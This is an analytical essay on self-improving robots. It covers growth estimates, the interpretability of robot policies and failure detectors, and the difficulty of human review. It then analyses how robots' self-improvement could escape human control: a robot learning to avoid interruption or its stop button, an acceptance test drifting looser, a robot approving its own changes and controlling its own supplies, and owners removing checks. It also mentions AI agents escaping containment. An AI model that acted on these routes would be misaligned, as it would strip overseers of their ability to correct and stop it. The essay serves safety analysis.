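Mines take longer to build than factories. A LessWrong reader cited averages of more than ten years to find and assess a deposit, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction. A Forethought author answered that slow mines don't rule out yearly doublings. If a mine takes three years to build, the robots can start eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. This works for deposits that people have already found and assessed. If exploration still took ten years,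 prospectors would have to look for enough ore to supply an economy about 1,000 times as large as the one they started in.

Binder thinks governments could slow an industrial explosion by refusing permits but probably not stop it, because another state or country would allow the factories and become much richer. His argument is weaker for the early doublings, when new factories would still depend on parts from a few countries. Those countries could slow everyone else down by refusing to sell.

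Demand could also run out. During the Second World War, American arms production fell sharply as soon as the military stopped needing it. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is only three or four doublings. Growth beyond that would depend on new wants, such as custom-built mansions, or on military competition.

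### Would the doublings get faster?

In Binder's estimate, the technology and therefore the growth rate g stay the same, so growth is exponential, with no mathematical singularity. The economists Trammell and Korinek similarly find that machines able to copy themselves would raise the growth rate dramatically. Automating research as well would speed up this change, but automating research without production might not cause it.

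Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate because manufacturers learn from experience. In many industries, a product's cost halves after production has doubled a certain number of times. If robots become half as expensive to make, their growth rate doubles. Using data from other industries, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the cost of robots would halve after every one to five doublings of their number.

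If this continued forever, it would produce a singularity in the mathematical sense. The table below assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| Doublings needed for the growth rate to double | Length of the eleventh doubling | Time until the number becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 hours | 2 years |
| 3 | 5 weeks | 4.8 years |
| 5 | 3 months | 7.7 years |

Davidson and Hadshar describe a robot population that grows faster than exponentially, but only for a limited time. They take days or weeks as the shortest doubling time robots could reach, and they expect growth to slow when the robots run short of matter and energy.

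Even that limited acceleration is uncertain. The authors found no trustworthy cost data for robots, and they acknowledge that one slow-improving kind of factory or machine could hold back everything else. Learning can also stop. One reader suggested that the work needed to gather firewood probably stayed about the same for hundreds of thousands of years, however much people gathered, until they had logging machines. The same reader thought superintelligent AI would learn more from each robot it built. An author agreed that it might, but expected mainly a one-time gain.

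### Nanotechnology and grey goo

Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate the fastest possible doubling time. Fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks, so self-copying machines with some ability to process information might double as quickly. They originally called this an upper bound. When a reader on LessWrong asked why machines could not outdo evolution, an author conceded the point, but added that something the size of a fruit fly might not be able to rebuild a whole economy.

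Another reader doubted that small size explains why living things multiply so quickly, because most of them feed on compounds that other organisms have made, whereas machines would have to extract their materials from rock. The author's counterexample was duckweed, a tiny floating plant that makes its own food and can double in days. But duckweed takes its materials from air and water, and has almost no structure to build.

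The engineer K. Eric Drexler described the extreme case in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. A microscopic machine that copied itself every 1,000 seconds would have more than 68 billion descendants after ten hours. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they had not run out of chemicals to build with long before. Drexler used the term "grey goo" for such machines when they spread uncontrolled and consume living things.

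Drexler said in 2004, "I wish I had never used the term." He thought it had made people afraid of ordinary nanotechnology. In a paper published that year, he and Chris Phoenix argued that nanotechnology does not need self-copying machines, which would be needlessly complicated and inefficient. Drexler had described an alternative in 1992, a desktop factory in which specialized machines stay in place and conveyor belts carry parts between them.

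## When would people stop understanding the robots?

Kurzweil's prediction of machines beyond human understanding, which appeared in Scientific American's *Machine Self-awareness* in 2010, does not specify what people would fail to understand. They might not understand how a robot's controller works, what machine-written code does, why a machine-designed part has its shape, or what has changed in the robot since someone last checked it.

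| What people don't understand | Does this already happen? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How the controller works inside | Yes, although researchers can read parts of it | Studies of vision-language-action models |
| What machine-written code does, because nobody has read it | Probably, in some experiments | ENPIRE's coding agents edit training code and run it on real robots without people |
| Why a body or part has its shape | Yes, for simple robots | Evolutionary searches produce a body and a score but no reasons |
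| What has changed, because updates arrive faster than people can review them | No clear case among working robots | Only arithmetic, so far |

Unread code is the easiest of these problems to fix, because someone can read it. A reward program like those Eureka writes is ordinary text, but an engineer can't tell from reading it how a policy trained with it will behave.

A part is hard to change when its purpose isn't stated. If a design search adds a small rib to a gripper's finger, the rib may stiffen the finger or may do nothing useful. Engineers can find out by measuring and simulating the finger, but until they do, they can't safely remove the rib to save weight.

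### Why a failure is hard to trace

Zhou and colleagues point out that a robot observes only partial, noisy traces of what happened, which makes failures hard to diagnose and improvements hard to verify. Engineers can't exactly repeat the contact between a robot's finger and a cup the way they can rerun a failed computer program with the same input.

A robot's parts also depend on one another, so a fault in one can look like a fault in another. Suppose a warehouse arm picks up 95 per cent of cups on Friday and 80 per cent on Monday. Over the weekend, the system installed a new object detector and a new policy, and added a grasp to its stored skills. The rubber pads on the fingers are three months old. Every failure looks the same on video, with the fingers closing and the cup staying on the table.

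| Possible source | What may have gone wrong | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The detector places the cup a centimetre too far left | Restore Friday's detector |
| Policy | The gripper closes too early or too gently | Restore Friday's policy |
| Stored skill | The arm uses a grasp meant for narrower cups | Switch off the new skill |
| Worn hardware | The smooth pads let the cup slip | Fit new pads |

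By the usual statistical standards, engineers need about 75 attempts with each setting to tell an 80 per cent success rate from a 95 per cent one. Testing Monday's arm and each of the four repairs takes 375 attempts, or a little over six hours at one minute per attempt.

The answer may still mislead the engineers. If the new policy grips more gently, it may work with fresh pads and fail only with worn ones. Restoring the old policy or fitting new pads then fixes the problem, so either test seems to have found the cause, although the failure needed both the new policy and worn pads. To find every such combination by brute force, the engineers would have to test all 16 arrangements of the four parts, which takes 20 hours. With ten parts, it would take 53 days. Better experimental designs need fewer tests, but the pads keep wearing during testing, and a robot that is still learning keeps changing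 too.

Installing one update at a time would avoid much of this difficulty. It would also slow the robot's improvement, so a company in a hurry has a reason not to do it.

### Reading a robot's policy

A neural network turns each camera image and instruction into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces a movement. Interpretability researchers try to find out what these numbers represent. They can check whether a pattern in the numbers appears whenever some fact is true, such as "the gripper is near the bowl". They can also steer the robot by forcing the pattern on, then see whether the movement changes as expected.

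In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) made what they describe as the first attempt to do this with large robot models. They looked for neurons linked to words such as "fast", "slow" and "up" in two models, OpenVLA and π0-FAST. In simulation, artificially activating OpenVLA's "fast" neurons moved the arm about 28 per cent further on average than activating its "slow" ones. The model had evidently kept some of the meanings it learned from text, although its later training rewarded only correct movements.

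Single neurons often mix several meanings, so most later studies use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few "features" chosen from thousands. Each feature is meant to have one meaning, but that isn't always the case. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns that a robot can succeed at a task without a general understanding of it, so its policy may contain no clean concepts to find.

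Researchers disagree about how common general features are. In an earlier study by Swann and colleagues, at most one feature in ten was general, and in OpenVLA fewer than one in 200. The rest responded only to a narrow set of scenes or recordings. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) say these figures were low because the earlier study averaged all the activations for each camera frame before looking for features. They kept the activations separate, named features by a fixed rule, and dropped any name that didn't hold in new recordings. They found many general features.

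Steering experiments show why a feature's correct name isn't enough to predict its effect. For 12 of 14 kinds of movement in OpenVLA, artificially activating the named feature made the arm move as the name suggested in at least 92 per cent of steps. In π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, the features controlled the arm in reverse. Activating the feature named for movement in one direction reduced such movements from 36 to 6 per cent of steps, so an engineer who trusted the label would have pushed the arm the wrong way.

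Another approach can trace a behaviour back to the recordings the robot learned it from. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) uses small groups of numbers as features, because a quantity such as the hand's position needs more than one number. The researchers found a feature in π0.5 that became active when the robot recovered from a missed grasp. They identified the moments that activated it, about 1.4 per cent of the training data, and retrained the model so that it did not learn from them. When a person then closed the gripper too early, the robot took four to seven times as long to reopen it (the paper's table and text give different figures). It still completed all 20 ordinary trials.

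The same researchers redirected a robot from the object named in its instruction to a different one in all 60 trials. They acknowledge they can't fully explain how such features arise or contribute to the policy's calculations.

A policy can also look as if it understands a task when it has learned something narrower. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a policy's activations during one task and inserted them while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. In 99.6 per cent of comparisons across 1,968 simulated episodes, the movements of the policy π0.5 were closer to the original task's path than to the new task's. If the activations had meant "pick up the cup", the robot should have looked for the cup in the new scene.

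They repeated the experiment on a real arm after moving the object 10 to 15 centimetres. With the inserted activations, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. It went to the object's new position without them, so the policy does use its cameras. But the part that generates movements seems to store places rather than objects. The effect was weaker in two other models, at 52 and 57 per cent. When told not to do a task, π0.5 still did it in 29 of 30 attempts.

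In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) altered the instructions given to π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and traced the effects through the layers that produce movements. The effects were large in both models when "left" became "right" or the instruction was blank, but comparatively small when the instruction named an object that wasn't there. The method shows where words influence the movement but doesn't show whether the model interpreted them correctly.

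A quicker, approximate version of the method agreed well with the exact one for GR00T but not for π0.5. So a tool that is reliable for one robot model may need rechecking on another, and perhaps on a heavily updated version of the same model.

None of these methods can yet show that a policy lacks a dangerous tendency. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of the cases they tried, depending on the model. This is probably because the models store the same information in several places, so deleting the feature linked to an unwanted behaviour might not remove the behaviour.

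### Alarms from inside the policy

People may not need to know what a policy's activations mean to notice that something is wrong. The detector in *SAFE* (2025) is trained on recordings of a robot's successes and failures. At each step, a small network computes a failure score from the policy's activations, and an alarm goes off if the score passes a threshold. In simulation, on tasks the detector had not seen, a randomly chosen failure scored higher than a randomly chosen success about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

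A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the threshold from a separate group of successful attempts. If the user chooses a 5 per cent limit, the method guarantees that at most 5 per cent of new successful attempts will set off an alarm. The guarantee assumes that the new attempts come from the same conditions as the old ones.

The guarantee also covers only false alarms. If 900 of 1,000 attempts succeed, it allows an average of up to 45 false alarms but doesn't require the detector to catch any of the 100 failures. A detector that never raised an alarm would meet it. *FailureSpot* (2026), which tries to identify the moment when an attempt goes wrong, sets its threshold the same way.

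Conditions change when robots leave the laboratory. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the attempts used to train a failure detector and set its threshold. With the model π0 on a real robot, this raised the detector's F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54. (F1 is high when a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct.) Calling every attempt a failure would have scored 0.73. That comparison is a little unfair to the detector, because more than half of the attempts did fail and the detector's score is an average over nine thresholds, some of them very strict. With π0-FAST, the improved detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for calling every attempt a failure.

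Rajaprakash and colleagues kept the policy fixed. A robot that improves itself changes its policy, which changes the activations that the detector reads. The threshold then loses its guarantee until someone resets it using new successful attempts.

Detecting a failure is also easier than explaining it. Ahmed and colleagues tested detectors on a real robot that had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. The best one caught 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. A language model then wrote a diagnosis from the named features. It identified the right kind of failure in only 3 of the 8 stove failures that could be scored, and in 15 of 48 simulated failures of OpenVLA. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to gaps in their list of concepts, which doesn't cover every stage of a task.

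Other papers address the same gap. *VLA-Scope* (2026) predicts failure with a simple formula, so engineers can see how much the robot's movements and its internal activations each contributed to the prediction. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a detector that predicts the kind of failure, which would help a robot choose a remedy. But the detector chooses from a fixed list, and a robot that keeps changing may fail in ways that aren't on it.

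### How many updates can people review?

Even perfectly readable updates would be no use if nobody had time to read them. The number of reviewers a fleet needs is

reviewers = (robots × updates per robot per day × minutes per update) ÷ (minutes each reviewer works per day)

The following figures are illustrative. They assume that an update takes 15 minutes to review and that each reviewer spends six hours a day reviewing.

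| Fleet | Updates a day | Hours of review | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 robots, two updates each | 200 | 50 | 9 |
| 1,000 robots, two updates each | 2,000 | 500 | 84 |
| 10,000 robots, two updates each | 20,000 | 5,000 | 834 |
| 10,000 robots with one shared policy | 20 | 5 | 1 |

How a company organizes its robots' learning matters more than how many robots it has. If each robot learns separately, reviewers have more work as the fleet grows. If all the robots share one policy, one person can read every update, but a mistake they miss reaches every robot in a fleet of 10,000.

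Reviewers who check a random sample of updates can miss most of the dangerous ones. Ten reviewers could examine 240 of the 2,000 daily updates from 1,000 separate learners, or 12 per cent. If one update in 500 were dangerous, four would arrive each day, and the team would on average examine only one of them every two days.

Updates that are harmless separately can also be harmful together, like the gentler grip and the worn pads. The 20 daily updates to a shared policy form 190 pairs. Checking every pair for 15 minutes would take more than 47 hours of work a day, which would require eight people instead of one. Automatic tests could do most of this work, but people would then have to understand what the tests miss.

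### Can people control what they don't understand?

People control many things they only partly understand. Riders manage horses without knowing how a horse's brain works. Doctors used anaesthetics for generations before anyone could explain in detail how they cause unconsciousness, and no single engineer knows every part of an airliner. On this argument, people need only be able to predict the behaviour that matters and step in when it goes wrong to have control.

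The argument is sound for a robot that stays the same, but drugs and aircraft are reassuring largely because they don't change after testing. A patient receives the compound that doctors tested. A manufacturer that changes a drug's formula or the design of an aircraft's wing normally has to provide new evidence of safety.

Animals are a better comparison for robots that learn, since animals keep changing after their training and people still manage them. But a horse changes slowly and within the limits of its body. A fleet of robots can receive a new policy within minutes, whereas if one horse learns to open a gate, the others don't all know how by the next morning.

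Frequent changes also make testing much less informative. If a robot makes no dangerous movement in 300 attempts, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it makes one in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, they need 30,000 attempts without a dangerous movement, which would take a single robot three weeks at one minute per attempt. A robot that updates its policy every day would change before it could finish the test. A hundred identical robots could finish in five hours, if that many were available.

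Engineers could skip much of this testing if they understood the robot. If they knew that an update affected only how quickly the arm carries cups, most of their earlier evidence about its grip would still count. Interpretability methods can't yet show this, because features can work in reverse or have hidden duplicates. People can therefore control a robot they don't understand, but the faster it changes, the more they must test it to make up for what they don't know.

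Hod Lipson, one of the engineers behind the self-copying cubes, told Scientific American that the less people can foresee problems, the more they need machines that adapt and make decisions for themselves. If he is right, people will have a reason to let robots change anyway, and robots will get the most freedom in the situations that people understand least.

The logician Selmer Bringsjord was less worried. He told the magazine that machines follow their programming, and that a properly programmed one won't acquire supernatural powers. His argument is most convincing for the parts of a robot that people write and that its updates cannot alter, such as the limit on gripper force in ENPIRE. People can know that the gripper can't exceed that limit without understanding the policy. But the limit wouldn't prevent harm that takes little force, such as handing a hot pan to a child.

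## What would it take for robots' self-improvement to escape human control?

Robots' self-improvement would permanently escape human control only if several conditions were met at once. The robots would have to propose and approve their own changes, keep those changes when their hardware changed, and obtain their own computing power, energy and parts. People would also have to be unable to stop them in time. No known robot meets all of these conditions, and different people control whether each one is met.

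| Condition | Who holds the power today | What would transfer it |
|---|---|---|
| The system proposes its own changes | Mostly engineers, but coding agents in some laboratories | Permission to edit the training code |
| It accepts them itself | People, who choose the updates or write the test that does | Permission to edit the test |
| It keeps them when its hardware changes | Engineers, who recalibrate and retest the robot | Skills and learning methods that work on new bodies without help |
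| It obtains computing, energy and parts | Cloud companies, utilities, suppliers and whoever pays them | Control of the accounts, and later of the factories |
| People cannot stop it in time | Operators, site owners and the company that sends out updates | Changes faster than people can respond, or robots that people cannot afford to switch off |

Whether a robotic system can propose and accept its own changes depends largely on what people permit. ENPIRE's coding agents were allowed to edit the training code but not the safety limits or the success check. An engineer could remove that restriction in minutes.

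A robot would also need to be able to keep its improvements when its hardware changes. A learned fix can stop working when someone replaces the gripper, so each repair or new model gives engineers an occasion to re-examine the robot. They would lose that occasion if the robot could retrain itself for any hardware it was given.

Self-improving robots could escape human control while still relying on people for supplies, as long as those people had a reason to keep providing them. That reliance looks like the strongest barrier, because no group of robots can make its own chips, bearings and magnets. But a profitable fleet's earnings can pay for electricity and spare parts through its owner's bank account, and the suppliers may not know or care how the fleet chooses its updates.

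The severity of a loss of control depends on which conditions hold. If the only problem is that people can't stop a robot in time, the result is an accident, which may end when the battery runs out a few hours later. If the system also proposes and accepts its own changes, it can keep changing while people try to regain control. The loss of control becomes very hard to reverse only if the supplies continue too.

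The five conditions are not independent, since a company that wants a fully automatic fleet might give it the training code, the acceptance test and a purchasing account in the same week. Multiplying the chances of the conditions would therefore give a wrong estimate of the overall risk. If each had a 10 per cent chance, the result would be one in 100,000, which would be correct only if they were independent.

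### Four routes to a loss of control

A simple malfunction, such as a broken sensor or a programming error, can send any machine out of control, but a robot that learns can keep malfunctioning after the fault is repaired. Suppose a robot arm's force sensor reads 20 per cent too low. The arm learns that a reading of 8 newtons is enough to hold a cup, when the real force is 10. After a technician fits a working sensor, the arm starts dropping cups because it now grips with only 8 newtons.

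The acceptance test can also loosen gradually. Zhou and colleagues warn that a system's verifier can drift towards accepting updates that pass its own checks but increase the physical risk. Suppose the original verifier rejects any policy that grips with more than 20 newtons, and the system may revise this limit by up to 2 per cent at a time. After 50 revisions, the limit could be about 54 newtons. Engineers who compared each version only with the one before would see just a small change each time and miss the total increase. To catch it, they would have to compare each version with the original limit, and keep that limit where the system could not edit it.

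Missing records can have the same effect. If a robot succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts, but a person has to step in during 15 of the successes, the robot succeeds alone only 75 times. A system that doesn't record the interventions will overestimate the policy's safety.

A more controversial possibility is that a robot's own aims would lead it to avoid correction, even if it isn't conscious and has no wish to survive. A robot that earns a point for each parcel it delivers earns nothing while it is switched off. If it trains on records of its interruptions, it may learn to avoid whatever leads to them. It could do this by carrying parcels more carefully or by staying away from the person with the stop button.

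Zhou and colleagues cite two theoretical studies of this problem. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) looked for ways to stop interruptions from influencing what a system learns. "The Off-Switch Game", by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), models when a machine that tries to serve a person would not disable its off switch.

Suppose a robot is considering an action worth 10 to a person if it helps and −20 if it harms them. The robot can act at once, or wait and let the person switch it off if the action would be harmful. Switching off is worth 0.

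| Chance that the action is helpful | Person's judgement | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Always right | −2 | 6 |
| 95% | Always right | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| 95% | Wrong 30% of the time | 8.5 | 6.35 |

Waiting is better as long as the robot is uncertain and the person judges well. In the last row, the robot is confident and the person often makes mistakes, so a robot that maximized this value would act without waiting. The result also assumes that the robot's goal is to serve the person. A robot that maximizes a fixed score for delivered parcels gains nothing by waiting.

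Neither study tested a robot. Software can escape containment while working on a task, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face. Escaping is different from resisting shutdown, but it would make the software harder to switch off.

Owners can also remove the checks, even when the robots have no fault or hidden aim. Suppose 1,000 robots each make 500 successful attempts a day, and a failure detector wrongly stops 5 per cent of them, or 25,000 a day. If each stop takes a worker one minute to clear, the company pays for more than 400 hours of work a day. A manager who makes the detector less sensitive saves most of that money immediately, while the harm from missed failures may not appear for months. Zhou and colleagues warn that raising alarm thresholds just to reduce interventions can conceal a decline in safety.

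Some owners might remove checks on their robots to gain power. A commander who relies on soldiers, or a company that relies on workers, needs many people to go along with an order. Robots that obey without any check remove that need. The owner would still control the robots, so this isn't strictly an escape from human control, but everyone else would be in much the same position as if nobody controlled them. An owner who has removed the outside checks is also less likely to notice when the robots stop obeying.

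Of these routes, malfunction and the removal of checks require the fewest new assumptions, since machines already break and people already have reasons to skip checks to save time. Drift requires a system that can edit its own acceptance test. For a machine to escape control by pursuing its own aims, it would have to be capable enough to work around its supervisors, and current robots still have trouble with tasks such as opening unfamiliar doors.

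### Safeguards and what they assume

Engineers have several safeguards for robots that learn, but each depends on an assumption that an update can break. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the evidence concerns individual safeguards. Little of it shows whether a system stays safe when it revises its own improvement procedure.

An action filter checks each movement that the policy proposes and changes it if it would take the robot out of a safe region. One kind, the control barrier function, limits how quickly the robot may approach the edge of that region. Suppose an arm must stay at least 30 centimetres from a person who is standing still, and let h be the remaining distance to that margin. The filter requires

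dh/dt ≥ −αh

With α = 2 per second, the arm may approach the margin at up to 1 metre a second from 50 centimetres away, but at only up to 20 centimetres a second from 10 centimetres away. The permitted speed falls to zero at the margin, so the arm never crosses it.

The filter works only if the measured distance is correct and the motors can slow the arm as required. If an updated vision system overestimates distances by 40 centimetres, the arm can still be moving at up to 20 centimetres a second when it touches the person, even though the filter hasn't changed.

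A filter can also make a dangerous policy look safe, because it corrects the worst movements before anyone sees them. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend logging both the movement the policy proposed and the one the robot made. If the filter corrects movements more often after an update, the policy has probably become worse, even if no accident has happened.

A backup controller takes over when a monitor detects danger, but this works only if the robot is still in a position from which the backup can recover. For example, suppose a warehouse cart travels at 2 metres a second. If the monitor needs 0.2 seconds to react and the backup brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the cart stops within 1.4 metres. A monitor that detects obstacles 1.5 metres ahead is then just sufficient. If an update raises the speed to 3 metres a second, the cart needs 2.85 metres to stop, and the same monitor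 will react too late.

Protected safety rules are limits that the improvement procedure cannot edit. They work only if they still describe the hazard after the rest of the system has changed. For example, a rule might forbid an estimated collision risk above a certain value. If the system retrains the network that estimates the risk, the estimate can stop reflecting the real danger even though the rule is unchanged. The rules also need protection from indirect access. A coding agent that reads logs or documents may find instructions to disable a limit, and Zhou and colleagues insist that such instructions must never authorize it to do so.

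An outside evaluator, whose tests the system cannot read or alter, can catch a verifier that has become too lenient. But it only measures what its tests cover, and a good average can hide rare disasters. Suppose a safety score allows an average of one point of damage per 100 attempts. If a chipped cup counts as one point and an injury as 100, a robot that chips 100 cups in 10,000 attempts meets the limit, and so does one that breaks nothing but injures one person in the same number of attempts. The evaluator's errors also need to be independent of the system's. If one learned model both proposes movements and judges their safety, the same error can lead it to propose a dangerous movement and approve it.

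Zhou and colleagues distinguish accepting an update from releasing it. Acceptance means that later versions of the robot will build on the update. Release is a separate authorization to use it on a physical robot, under stated conditions and safeguards. A system could therefore accept a hundred updates in simulation, and people could still refuse to release any of them.

The people who authorize an update need good evidence that it is safe. They should test the policy, cameras, monitor and backup controller together, because each may work alone but fail in combination. They should also repeat old safety tests. In simulated experiments cited by Zhou and colleagues, Coursey and colleagues (2026) found that robots that remembered how to do old tasks did not reliably do them safely. Stronger penalties for unsafe behaviour sometimes made the robots less successful at the task, which gives companies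 a reason to keep the penalties weak. People can also review only so many updates, so they may end up authorizing some without time to check the evidence.

### Proofs that survive some updates

Mathematical proof gives a stronger guarantee than testing, but it usually holds only for a system that does not change. Fulton and Platzer (2019) found a way to preserve safety through some updates. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, their method revises the model of the robot's surroundings, the control rules and the safety proof together. The robot discards models that do not fit what it observes while operating.

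Suppose, for example, that engineers don't know how slippery the warehouse floor is, so they give the cart three models of how hard it can brake. It can brake at 3 metres per second squared on a dry floor, 2 on a damp one and 1 on an oily one. If an obstacle might appear 2 metres ahead and the cart could brake at once, the highest safe speeds are about 3.5, 2.8 and 2 metres a second. At first the cart has to keep to the lowest speed, because any of the models might be true. If it then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it can rule out the damp and oily floors and safely go faster.

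The proof covers every floor on the list, which doesn't include ice. If the cart can brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared on ice, it needs 4 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, twice the available distance. The proof contains no error, but it assumes that one of the candidate models is accurate, and none of them is accurate for ice.

The method therefore suits updates of a known kind, such as a new estimate of friction or braking power. It gives no guarantee for a coding agent that can rewrite any part of the training program, because nobody can list the possible results in advance.

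### How risk adds up over many updates

Even a robot that is very safe in each round of improvement can be fairly dangerous over its lifetime. Let V_k be the event that the robot violates a safety rule in round k, and let δ_k be an upper limit on its probability. Then

P(V_1 or V_2 or … or V_K) ≤ δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_K

If a robot goes through one round of self-improvement a day, and the chance of a violation in each round is at most 1 in 10,000, the chance of any violation in a year is at most 365 × 0.0001, or 3.65 per cent, whether or not the rounds are independent. But the limit for each round has to be valid for the robot as it is in that round.

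The following table compares the sum of the risks with the exact probability for independent rounds.

| Case | Sum of the risks | Exact probability if the rounds are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 365 rounds at 1 in 10,000 | 3.65% | 3.58% |
| 3,650 rounds at 1 in 10,000 | 36.5% | 30.6% |
| 100 rounds at 1 in 10,000, then 265 at 1 in 100 | 266% | 93% |

In the last case, an update after round 100 makes the robot a hundred times more dangerous. A sum above 100 per cent gives no information about the risk, and the engineers might not know that anything is wrong. If they keep using the old limit, they will still calculate 3.65 per cent for a robot that will almost certainly break a safety rule that year.

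No fixed limit above zero on the risk from each round can keep the total risk small forever, so the limits would have to shrink. If the first limit were 1 in 10,000 and each later limit were half the one before, the total risk would never exceed 1 in 5,000. But by the twentieth round, the engineers would have to show that the risk from that round was below about 1 in 5 billion.

Testing could not show that a robot's self-improvement stays within a strict limit on risk. Zhou and colleagues point out that the risk of a round includes its rejected trials, recoveries and resets, so even a limit of 1 in 10,000 per round is demanding. If a round contains 1,000 movements, the risk per movement has to be about 1 in 10 million. To demonstrate that with 95 per cent confidence, a robot would have to make about 30 million movements without a violation, which would take 57 years at one movement a minute.

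Achieving such low risks requires evidence from something other than testing, such as a motor too weak to hurt anyone, a fence, or a proof whose assumptions people can check. A weak motor has the further advantage that no software update can raise its maximum force.

### Why stopping a robot is different from stopping a program

An operator who stops a program can usually leave it stopped without further danger. A robot may be moving, holding something heavy or standing on two legs. The stop command also has to reach it, and its motors or brakes have to respond. People keep control only if

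time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until serious harm

A factory arm is bolted to the floor and usually has brakes that lock its joints when the power goes off. A humanoid stays upright only because its controller keeps correcting its balance, so an emergency stop that cuts the power can make it fall and could injure the person the stop was meant to protect. A 70-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres releases about 550 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from more than five metres.

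To keep a humanoid from falling when its power is cut, engineers usually use a controlled stop, in which the robot kneels or sits down before the power goes off. This takes a second or more and needs a working balance controller, so the robot may not be able to kneel if the fault is in the controller. A humanoid that learns therefore needs a separate, simple way to get down safely that updates to its main policy cannot alter. Engineers would have to retest it whenever the robot got new arms or carried a different load, because both affect its balance.

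Fleets create another problem, because an error in a shared policy affects many robots at once. Suppose an update causes a dangerous movement once in every 1,000 hours of work. A single robot working day and night would make one about every six weeks, but a fleet of 10,000 would make ten an hour. If the company took three hours to notice the problem and withdraw the update, the fleet would have made about 30 dangerous movements.

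A staged release reduces this risk. If the company first gives the update to 100 robots and watches them for 30 hours, it collects 3,000 hours of experience. In that time the fault will occur three times on average, and the company has a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The safeguard depends on the company being willing to delay the full release by those 30 hours.

Stopping a whole fleet can cause harm too, as when driverless cars blocked junctions in San Francisco. A hospital that had replaced its night porters with robots would have to find people to do the work before it could switch them all off. The more people depend on robots, the more disruptive it is to stop them, and an operator who expects to be blamed for a needless shutdown may hesitate. People could therefore lose control of robots even if the robots would still stop immediately when told to.

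### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, contains specific rules for machines that change after they leave the factory. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. For machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy, its main requirements are:

- The control system must keep the machine within a defined task and movement space.
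- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- The machine must be able to record the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for a year.

Other rules in the regulation apply to all machines but matter most for those that learn. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during the learning phase. Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping.

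These rules allow a robot to improve itself by proposing and accepting its own changes, as long as they stay within the limits. But the requirement for a defined task would be hard to meet for a household robot that teaches itself whatever its owner asks for, unless the manufacturer could define the task very broadly and still assess its risks.

A balancing robot raises a different difficulty. The regulation requires that people can stop moving parts without hindrance, and that no moving part or object held by the machine falls. A humanoid that drops a box when its power goes off meets the first requirement but not the second.

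#### Which learning systems need an outside assessment?

The strictest procedure applies to learning systems that perform safety functions, such as a learned detector that stops a robot arm when a person comes near. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), manufacturers of products in this category must involve a notified body, an outside organization that a government has approved to assess products. A robot that learns to fold shirts but relies on conventional safety systems would not fall into this category just because it gets better at folding.

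The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that the term covers any component that learned its behaviour in training, even if the learning stopped before the component went on sale. A narrower reading would include only components that continue to change. Intertek has a commercial interest in the broader reading, which would bring many more products to testing companies. Still, that reading reflects a real problem, because a frozen neural network can be just as hard to predict as one that is still learning. If a network is still learning, the version in use may also differ from the one that was assessed.

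#### Changes after the sale

When manufacturers put a machine on the market, they must assess the hazards they can foresee from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour. This rule is reasonable for a robot arm that adjusts its grip within fixed limits, but much less helpful for a system that rewrites its own training code, because the manufacturer can't foresee what the code will be after a hundred revisions.

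The regulation also has a category for unforeseen changes, called substantial modifications. A physical or digital change counts as one if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it requires further protection. That protection must be either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. A new leg that makes a robot tip over would probably qualify. A learned habit of handing people hot pans creates a hazard, but it might not qualify if retraining the robot would fix it.

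Somebody also has to notice the change, and the regulation helps by requiring machines to identify the software they need to operate safely and to collect evidence of changes to their software. It also requires a log of safety-software versions to be kept for five years after each upload. These records would help investigators but wouldn't stop a bad update from running.

The regulation covers companies that build machines for their own use as well as those that sell them. A European company whose robots built more robots for its own factory would therefore count as a manufacturer, with a manufacturer's duties for each new robot.

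#### The link to the AI Act

Many machines would have had to meet both the Machinery Regulation and the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems. In July 2026 the EU changed this by moving machinery to a part of the AI Act under which only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

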